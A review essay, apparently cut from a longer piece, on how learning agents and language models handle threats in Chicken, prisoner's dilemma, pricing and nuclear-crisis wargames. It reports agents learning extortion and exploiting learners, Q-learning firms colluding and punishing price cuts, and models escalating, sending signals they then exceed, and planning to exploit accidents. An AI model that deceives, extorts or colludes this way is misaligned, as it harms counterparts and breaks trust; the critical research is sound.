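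The result held up well when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the set-up. They changed the letters that stood for the actions to create opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged at least 2.95 against each. When they listed the actions in the opposite order, both agents began by swerving 99% of the time. The shaper then needed an extra reward for exploring, and in one run it never discovered that going straight gave a higher reward. Its average fell to 2.77.

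They also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two independent learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, and that learner won four of five runs. But when they changed the other agent's letters so that it started out bolder, the better-informed learner lost every run. A shaper facing an opponent with the same letters averaged 2.99. Extra information alone is therefore not enough to win, and the check confirms that a small initial bias can easily decide who wins between independent learners.

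Garcia Segura and colleagues did not rule out that the shaper won by learning more slowly. Its learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and it kept its weights fixed for five games at a time. In the simplified game with Hutter's payoffs, slower learning can be enough to win. If A starts at 0.4 and B at 0.6, and both learn independently with equal step sizes, B ends up going straight. If A's step size is a tenth of B's, B becomes cautious before A has changed much, and A wins. An independent learner as slow as the shaper would be a useful comparison.

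ShapeLLM's results in Chicken all come from a shaper facing an independent learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues never paired two shapers, so it remains unclear whether language models would crash as LOLA agents do. They also note that their agents could not talk to each other, which might make shaping easier or harder.

Another recent method, Advantage Alignment, works with more than two agents and with limited information. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that it adds one term to the quantity an agent learns from. This term is the agent's recent performance relative to its expectations, multiplied by how much its current action helps the others. An agent therefore learns to help the others when it has done better than expected and to harm them when it has done worse. In Chicken, going straight is the harmful action, so two agents that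 have just crashed unexpectedly might make each other bolder, though this is only a guess from the formula.

### Which algorithm would a developer choose?

Developers choose which learning algorithm their agents use, and each wants an agent that does well against the others' agents. Hutter treats this choice as a game. For agents playing the game with *x* and *y*, the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would be better off if both chose SOS, but each gets more by choosing LOLA whatever the other chooses.

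In Chicken, a look-ahead rate of 3 was the best reply to every rate in Hutter's table, or close enough that chance could explain the difference. If both developers choose it, their agents average 21.2, about the same as independent learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two LOLA agents with a rate of 3 got 29.8 each, almost the full reward for cooperating, compared with 10 each for independent learners.

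Lu and colleagues' scores imply a much more dangerous choice. Suppose each developer can submit either an independent learner or a LOLA agent. If both submit independent learners, each gets 0. If only one submits LOLA, that developer gets 0.94 and the other gets −0.97. If both submit LOLA, each gets −85.96. The developers are themselves playing Chicken, with submitting LOLA equivalent to going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each would submit LOLA about 1% of the time.

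In this game, developers would always prefer M-FOS to an independent learner, because it scores higher against all three kinds of opponent. Two M-FOS agents also almost never crash. But a developer who expects to face M-FOS gets 0.87 by submitting LOLA and only −0.01 by submitting M-FOS, so LOLA is still tempting. It stops being tempting if M-FOS can choose its starting policy, because LOLA then gets −1.5. Lu and colleagues don't report what happens when two M-FOS agents can both choose their starting policies.

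## Can agents learn to threaten, and do they carry the threat out?

An agent that punishes a partner loses reward before it gains any benefit. Suppose an agent in repeated Chicken faces a partner that has gone straight in every round so far. With Hutter's payoffs, the agent loses 30 a round by punishing the partner, and it can recover that loss only if the partner later backs down. A partner that hasn't yet learned to react to punishment won't back down, so the agent learns to stop punishing. The partner then never learns to react, because the agent doesn't punish it for long enough.

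A threat that works creates a different problem, because the partner rarely refuses and the agent gets little practice at punishing refusals. If the partner refuses once in a thousand rounds, the agent can learn how well its response works only from that round. An agent that stores its responses in a table, with a separate entry for each situation, will keep its old response in the meantime. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on the other 999 rounds can gradually change its response to a refusal, and nobody would find out until the partner refused again.

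### When is punishment worth learning?

Punishment can only pay if the same agents meet repeatedly, remember what happened and give enough weight to later rounds. To see how much weight is enough, take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 40 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 if both cooperate, 10 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

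30/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 40 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 30 ≥ 40 − 30*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/3. If both players defect for only one round as punishment and then go back to cooperating, the defector gains 10 now and loses 20 in the next round, so *δ* must be at least 1/2.

Permanent punishment is believable in the prisoner's dilemma because neither player could gain by ending it alone. An agent that defects against a defector gets 10 instead of 0, so punishing also raises its immediate payoff. In Chicken, an agent that punishes a partner who keeps going straight gives up 30 every round. Evidence that agents punish in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that they would do so in Chicken.

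The calculation shows that the threat holds once both agents have learned it, but not how they would learn it. Here, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 10 in the current round, and the partner's cooperation always raises it by 30. Let *r* be the partner's probability of cooperating after the player cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the player defects. Cooperating is worthwhile only if 30*δr* is greater than 10, so even an agent that values the future almost as much as the present needs *r* to be above 1/3. Untrained agents hardly react to each other, so *r* starts near 0 and both learn to defect. Neither has a reason to start rewarding cooperation, because its partner wouldn't respond.

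### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a much more demanding kind of threat. A player's surplus is its average payoff minus what it gets when both players defect. A player that remembers only the previous round can fix its own surplus at a chosen multiple of the other's, whatever the other does. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate.

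Their example sets the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the multiple at 3. The surplus in a single round is the payoff minus 1.

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Victim's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × victim's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
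| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating in the next round, the extortioner starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, then adds the number in the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game, it switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these additions average zero. The fourth column therefore averages zero too, which makes the extortioner's average surplus three times the victim's.

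If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim then averages 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73, compared with 3 each if both always cooperated. If the victim refuses and always defects, both get 1 per round, so the victim loses 0.91 and the extortioner loses 2.73.

Press and Dyson simulated victims that repeatedly made small changes to increase their own score, much as an independent learner does. Against an extortioner with a multiple of 5, every victim they tried ended up cooperating fully, although they did not prove this always happens. A victim that expects the extortioner to adapt might instead refuse and wait for a better offer. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, so extortion works best as a threat backed by a commitment.

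People sometimes give in too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More sophisticated programs are harder to exploit. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies, some of which could recognise extortion and adapt to it.

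### Do learning agents discover extortion?

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to maximise their reward over the whole period in which an independent learner adapted to them. These agents learned to extort their partners in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they started out always defecting. The researchers compared 64 of the learned policies with Press and Dyson's formula, which fitted them well but did not fit random policies.

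They then replaced these simple policies with neural networks that could remember many earlier games. Each agent played 20 games of ten rounds against a learner that updated its policy after every game. Defection was rare in the early games, and the agent exploited its partner's cooperation towards the end. This looks more like baiting than threatening, since the agent made cooperation attractive before taking advantage of it.

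*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) reports an even more unequal result with a method called Shaper. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Shaper averaged −0.1 per round and the independent learner −2.8. These averages imply that Shaper defected against a cooperating partner in about nine rounds out of ten, and that both cooperated in the rest.

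Khan and colleagues call this behaviour extortion-like, but a victim of Press and Dyson's strategy gains by giving in. This learner lost by it, since it would have got at least −2 by always defecting. Shaper seems to have exploited the way its partner learned, and a partner that understood the game would have refused to give in.

In a harder version of the game, both agents moved around a grid and collected coins that determined how likely they were to cooperate. Shaper averaged 22.4 and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two independent learners. Early on, Shaper picked up most of the coins that stood for defection, which left its partner little choice but to cooperate. Removing a partner's options is neither extortion nor a threat, and it made both agents better off in this game.

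Agents can learn extortion without a special method for shaping other agents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, first trained an agent against many different fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It learned to work out during the game which strategy it was facing and respond accordingly. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent, an independent learner, which learned to extort it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, so the second agent could observe directly how its own behaviour changed its partner's.

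### What happens when both agents extort?

If two extortioners with fixed strategies each insist on three times the other's surplus, both must end up with no surplus, so in the prisoner's dilemma both eventually defect forever. But extortion also rewards a partner for cooperating, so the outcome can change if the agents keep learning.

Meulemans and colleagues trained two agents to extort independent learners, then trained the two against each other. Both became cooperative, because each was now learning independently and found that cooperating was the best response to an extortioner. Weis and colleagues also found that two extortioners became cooperative when trained against each other.

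A group made up only of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, but a group that also included independent learners came to cooperate. The learning-aware agents could extort the independent learners, and doing so taught them to make their behaviour depend on their partner's. Cooperation also depended on how the agents learned, because even the mixed group defected when Meulemans and colleagues used the M-FOS update rule with the same neural network.

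Weis and colleagues trained agents to cooperate by having each one play half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without telling it which it was facing. Without the fixed strategies, the agents defected. They also defected when told whom they were facing, because they no longer had to adapt during the game and so could not be extorted. Making agents easier to identify could therefore remove the pressure to cooperate.

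LOLA agents sometimes failed to make this change. Meulemans and colleagues let each agent assume that its partner would take several ordinary learning steps instead of one. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they assumed few steps, but both got low rewards when they assumed 20. When the researchers froze one of these low-reward agents and trained a new independent learner against it, the frozen agent extorted the learner. The low rewards therefore came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from agents that had learned to defect unconditionally.

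Agents that have never met can also do badly together. Khan and colleagues trained several kinds of shaper against independent learners, then paired them, with their weights fixed, in the coin-collecting version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two Shaper agents got about 16.5 each, but when Shaper played M-FOS, they got 7.3 and 5.1. Two copies of a simpler shaper with no memory got 0 each, less than two independent learners would.

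The risk is greater in Chicken. Press and Dyson point out that strategies of this kind exist mathematically in every repeated game with two players and two actions, although some would require impossible probabilities. In one possible strategy for Hutter's payoffs, the extortioner swerves with probability 3/4 after both players swerved, 1/2 after only the partner went straight, 1/6 after only the extortioner did, and 1/4 after a crash. This fixes the extortioner's average payoff at three times the partner's, including when both are negative.

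| Partner | Extortioner's average payoff | Partner's average payoff | Rounds that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 36 | 12 | 0% |
| Always goes straight | −20 | −6.7 | 67% |
| Uses the same strategy | 0 | 0 | 43% |

The partner's best response is always to swerve. If the partner refuses, the extortioner keeps punishing it, even though the extortioner could get 0 by swerving and loses three times as much from the punishment as the partner does. Two agents that both use the extortion strategy crash almost seven times as often as players in the mixed equilibrium.

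Further training might teach two such agents to swerve together, or it might push them into the fixed roles that independent learners usually adopt. Neither Meulemans et al. nor Weis et al. used Chicken in the experiments where extortion turned into cooperation, so their results don't show which would happen.

Meulemans and colleagues included a more direct form of punishment in a game where two agents pick apples and clean a river. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and each agent does better if the other does the cleaning. An agent can spend a turn zapping its partner, which usually freezes it for five turns. As learning-aware agents trained together, they zapped less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with other methods. They may have zapped less because the threat of being zapped worked, or because both had stopped zapping regardless of what the other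 did. To tell which, a researcher would have to replace one agent with a partner that never cleans and see whether the other agent zaps it.

### Learning to refuse an unfair offer

Hutter examined threats in a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer splits $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts an equal split but can refuse an unequal one. Refusing leaves both with nothing, so it costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8.

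An independent learner in the responder's position always becomes more willing to accept, since $2 is better than nothing. Once it accepts more than five in eight unfair offers, the proposer earns more on average by making them. SOS doesn't change the direction of the responder's learning, but LOLA sometimes does, because it takes into account that a responder who refuses more often gives the proposer a reason to be fair.

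Suppose the responder accepts half of all unfair offers, the proposer makes fair offers half the time, and the look-ahead rate is 1. Slightly increasing the responder's log-odds of accepting an unfair offer then earns it money at a rate of $0.22 per unit, because it refuses fewer offers. But it also shifts the proposer's next update toward unfair offers, which costs the responder $0.49 per unit. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the responder learns to refuse unfair offers.

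Repeating this calculation for other proposers shows that a responder that accepts half of all unfair offers learns to refuse them only while the proposer is fair between about 27% and 93% of the time. Outside that range, refusing hardly changes the proposer's policy, so the responder learns to accept again. A threat that made the proposer fair more than 93% of the time would therefore begin to fade, but slowly, because the responder would seldom receive an unfair offer. Hutter plotted the direction of learning for different pairs of policies instead of training agents, so his results don't show which policies two agents would end up with.

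### Punishment by pricing algorithms

The best evidence that learning agents carry out punishments comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated firms set prices repeatedly in the same market. Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. Here the situation was the prices that the firms had charged recently. After each round, the firm updated one entry:

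new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [profit + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next situation].

The learning rate, *α*, determines how much the latest round counts. The last term lets a firm learn that a price cut that is profitable today leads to low profits tomorrow. The firms tried random prices during training, so each had many chances to learn how to respond when its rival charged less.

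The firms learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly price. They did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained firm to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to high prices. Prices were less inflated with more competitors, but remained high with three or four.

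High prices alone would not have shown that the firms had learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms that had no memory and ignored the future still restricted output, which raises prices, and they restricted it even more than the other firms did. A firm without memory cannot punish, so these firms may have failed to learn that producing more would be more profitable.

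For example, suppose that two agents without memory are playing the prisoner's dilemma. They estimate that cooperation earns 30 and defection earns 10, because they have previously defected only at the same time. They ignore the future, have a learning rate of 0.1 and choose at random in 1% of rounds, so each tries defecting about once in 200 rounds. Defecting alone earns 40, but an agent must do it 11 times before its estimate for defection rises above 30. The agents therefore keep cooperating for roughly 2,200 rounds without any threat. With a learning rate of 0.01, this would last about 22,000 rounds.

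Forcing one agent to deviate shows whether the agents cooperate because of a threat or by accident, since agents that cooperate by accident have no punishment to carry out. Calvano and colleagues also argue that their firms' strategies were best responses to each other, or close to it. They add that firms would quickly abandon an algorithm that made large mistakes, so one that had learned to punish would be the greater concern.

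The return to high prices is as important as the price cut in showing that the firms had learned a conditional strategy. The cut alone might be an ordinary response to competition, because a firm with a cheaper rival often does better by lowering its own price. But if both firms had only been choosing the best price for the current round, they would have moved towards the competitive level and stayed there.

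The firms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. A firm trained elsewhere might not recognise a price cut as punishment, or might not know that raising its own price would end the punishment. A single forced cut also does not show how much profit a firm would sacrifice to enforce high prices against a rival that never stops undercutting it.

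## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Language models learn to continue text from an enormous body of human writing, and developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers have put such models in charge of countries in imaginary crises and recorded what they do. With few exceptions, the models kept the same weights throughout, unlike the pricing algorithms or the two copies of Gemma in the ShapeLLM experiments, and could adapt only by reading what had happened earlier in the game. Their strategies came from general training, which included a great deal of writing about nuclear deterrence. The experiments therefore show how a model responds to a description of a crisis, but not whether an agent would learn the same behaviour from rewards and crashes.

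*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two wargames from 2024 that drew attention to the subject. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

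### A nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer simulation with GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). In each game, one model led each of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

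On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose both a public signal of what it would do and an action. The two could differ. Both sides chose simultaneously from thirty actions, which the models saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne gave each action a number for scoring. These are some of them:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
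| −15 | Stop military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
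| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Any action at 125 or above also carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

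In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model that held more territory at the deadline won. The next table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

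Payne's best-known figure is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, but this counts every action at 450 or above, including two threats at 850 and 950. News coverage has made the figure more confusing. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies the same percentage to threats of nuclear strikes, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games.

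Most individual choices were much milder. Payne's counts imply that the models chose an action at 450 or above between 4% and 11% of the time. But both models chose on every turn, so they had many opportunities to do so in a single game.

### Is this game like Chicken?

In Payne's game, unlike in Chicken, a player facing an aggressive opponent gained territory by being even more aggressive. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was almost 4 points behind and close to defeat on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened its opponent's cities (850), while the opponent chose a lesser nuclear threat (350). The first copy gained nearly 9 points in two turns and won.

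Escalation also wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The rules treated only a full strategic attack by both sides on the same turn as mutual destruction, and this never happened. An accident escalated one side's action without ending the game for both, so it was not the kind of shared risk that Schelling had in mind.

The rules are also relevant to what may be Payne's most striking result, that no model made a concession in about 650 choices. Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models may treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

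A simpler explanation is that conceding achieved nothing. A player that proposed a ceasefire lost territory to any opponent that kept fighting, and the rules had no way to turn the proposal into a settlement. In some scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would make their allies defect. The result is therefore weak evidence of what these models would do if yielding prevented a disaster.

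The rules did not force models to escalate. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond 125, even though one was slowly losing territory.

### Did threats make opponents back down?

Opponents chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions (those at 125 or above). After actions at 450 or above, the figure was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% in an appendix, a difference of one case in 28.

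The models also made explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 such threats, or 27%. They de-escalated after 29% of Claude's 34 threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's 241, even though GPT-5.2 often did not do what it said it would.

Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of threats, but the other 73% of cases include opponents who carried on as before as well as those who escalated. Payne also does not compare this rate with the rate on turns that followed no threat. If opponents de-escalated after only 10% of those turns, that would suggest the threats helped, whereas a rate of 40% would suggest they backfired.

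Even with that comparison, a low rate of compliance would be unsurprising, because a player that complied lost territory and still faced the same opponent on the next turn.

### Claude's signals and actions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points. By that measure, Claude matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Gemini 50%, but Claude's rate changed greatly as the stakes rose.

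| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy in which Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. In his most extreme example, Claude signalled 175 on turn 40 and then chose 850. That was the last turn, so its opponent could not respond.

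Part of the pattern comes from the way Payne measured it. At the conventional levels, neighbouring actions are about 10 points apart, so Claude could go several steps beyond its signal and still count as having matched it. From 175 upwards, they are at least 50 points apart and usually more than 75, so almost any difference counts as a mismatch. Grouping the results by the action Claude took also contributes to the pattern. Few signals are higher than an action near the top of the ladder, so most mismatches there would be actions that exceeded the signal even if Claude had picked its signals at random.

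It is also unclear what the signals could achieve, because Payne describes their timing inconsistently. In his more detailed account, the opponent saw a signal only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a signal could build the sender's reputation but could not influence the opponent's choice on the same turn. Signals were also free to send, unlike the costly signals that Fearon analysed.

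### What changed as a deadline approached?

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games. Its opponents came to predict this restraint and escalated against it. In games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it reached 450 or above in every one.

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until defeat was otherwise certain. But the last turn also changes the incentives for any player, as it does against the retaliating bots in Melting Pot. GPT-5.2 gave this reason on the final turn of a contest with Claude over mineral deposits. It was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

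The evidence for an effect of deadlines comes from few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, the chance that none would be open-ended would be 3%. The mix of opponents also differed, with Claude in three of the four open-ended games and Gemini in five of the eight with deadlines. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

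A more serious problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one deadline scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The text of another included the statement that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that all options had to be considered. None of the open-ended scenarios included similar statements. The mineral scenario is better evidence for the effect of the deadline itself, because its text did not encourage nuclear use. One of Payne's footnotes quotes GPT-5.2 on turn 40 of a game in this scenario, still trying to avoid nuclear weapons. If the footnote is right, GPT-5.2 remained restrained in the same scenario when the deadline was not enforced.

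All three cases of full strategic war came in deadline games. Gemini chose it deliberately on turn 4 of the scenario that favoured striking first. The other two involved GPT-5.2, and Payne's accounts of them conflict. In his main text and an appendix, he reports that GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and that accidents raised both to 1000. In several footnotes, he writes that it chose 1000.

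Accidents are the more likely explanation, and the footnotes probably record the actions after the accidents. The moves from 950 to 1000 and from 725 to 1000 are one and three steps, both within the range the rules allowed. In the second game, GPT-5.2 described its choice as tactical strikes on military targets in the disputed territory, which fits the action at 725. Payne quotes no such description from the first game, so that case is harder to check.

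This also changes the meaning of the second attack. By Payne's own account, GPT-5.2 chose 725 on that turn, the same value it had signalled, and the accident turned that choice into an attack on cities. Payne nevertheless presents the attack as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint.

The program imposed accidents at random in 18 of the 21 games, though Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes them as actions the models chose. The prompts invited models to tell their opponents when an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Gemini instead planned to exploit one of its own accidents, reasoning that its opponent would now overestimate its willingness to take risks. Opponents generally mistook accidents for deliberate aggression.

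### How much came from the instructions?

Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 never. This resembles the feigned irrationality of Nixon's bomber flights, but the idea came partly from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its own behaviour.

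Payne replies that all three models received the same descriptions, played both leaders and still behaved differently. That is a good reason to think the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how much any of them would have escalated without such descriptions.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from their own wargame. Two nuclear-armed countries faced a crisis over a disputed border, and the models playing them set their own aims. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

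League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend more on the objectives in a game than on the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and they let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences from Payne's game mattered. An alternative explanation, which they attribute to Panda and Reddie, is that training data contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down.

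Models may also behave differently when a decision is presented as part of a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the experiment took part when the question was a move in an academic game. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the other side and won the game. The experiment therefore tested whether models would hold back from an attack that carried no risk to them, not whether they would engage in brinkmanship. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, with everything else unchanged.

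In Jacobs's report, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. These experiments can't show whether he is right, because the models had nothing at stake beyond the result of the game.

### Asking the same question many times

Payne's games took a lot of computation, and each was a single run of a highly random process. Jensen and colleagues gave up the interaction of a game so they could measure how stable the models' choices are. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about whether to escalate in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

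In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of responses that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

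The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, rising to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, at 58%, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

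This instability weakens any description of a model's "personality" based on a few games. If a model launched a nuclear strike in one out of five runs of a scenario, someone who ran it once would have an 80% chance of seeing no strike and calling the model restrained.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a strategic nuclear strike, it chose a nuclear option only 4.2 percentage points more often. In Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 every time. Frightening language alone may therefore explain little of its behaviour in those games. The final turn, the scoring and the long exchange with an opponent are all possible causes, but the two studies' formats differ too much to separate their effects.

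The country a model advised made more difference than the added sentences. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the responses on behalf of China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the variation is another sign that a model's apparent resolve depends heavily on its assigned role.

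The benchmark cannot show whether a model would carry out a threat, because each scenario ended after the model's first answer. It also gave the models no way to attach conditions, which matter most for studying threats. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all the scenarios, models that rejected the listed options tended to combine them or attach conditions, such as diplomacy with a more forceful action held in reserve.

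Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from people, so their results compare the models only with one another. Lamparth's earlier wargame compared models with people but included no nuclear options. Newer models have since replaced the three Payne tested, and the benchmark's results apply only to the versions it tested.

### Language models in a war of attrition

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) used contests much closer to the theory. It tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in Chicken and a war of attrition, before and after training on these games.

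In Chicken, the players were instructed to reach one of the two equilibria in which exactly one of them swerves. The model had difficulty doing this both before and after training. Letting the players talk first didn't solve the problem. Their messages were sensible and generally aimed at an equilibrium, but the players often failed to carry it out. Both players were copies of the same model, so neither had an obvious reason to be the one that swerved.

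In the war of attrition, each player decided every round whether to continue or surrender. A player that outlasted the other won a prize worth 5. Each player lost 2 in the first round, and half as much in each later round as in the one before. If both were still in the contest at round 30, it ended, and both kept their losses without winning the prize. Before training, this kind of shared loss was fairly common, especially near the end. After training it disappeared, and one player conceded while the other won.

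This game makes holding out unusually attractive, so the untrained model's persistence isn't clear evidence that it was too stubborn. The penalties for holding out can never total more than 4, which is less than the prize. After five rounds a player has already accumulated 3.875, so continuing can add at most 0.125.

The indifference condition from the earlier war of attrition shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the cost of the next round and *p* the probability that the opponent surrenders now. A player is indifferent between surrendering and waiting one more round if

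5*p* = (1 − *p*)*d*, so *p* = *d*/(5 + *d*).

Once both players have paid for the first round, *d* is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and each player surrenders with probability 1/6, then 1/11, then 1/21. If both followed this equilibrium perfectly, there would be about a 47% chance that neither ever surrendered and they ended with a shared loss. The program also made a player continue whenever its reply contained an error, which added to the shared losses.

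Huh and Mohapatra picked a target equilibrium and rewarded the trained model for choosing the actions that equilibrium required, so the model's success doesn't show that it discovered how to settle such contests. The contest also differs from brinkmanship because its costs were certain and shrank over time. A closer test would replace those costs with a growing chance of disaster and reward the model only for the outcome.

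## Do commitment devices prevent mutual harm or invite it?

A commitment device is a mechanism, such as a contract or published code, that binds an agent to a stated policy. Whether it makes the game of Chicken safer depends mainly on whether a player can use it alone. Crashes become more likely if each player can bind itself to going straight, but a device that binds the players only when both agree can get both to swerve.

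### Binding without conditions

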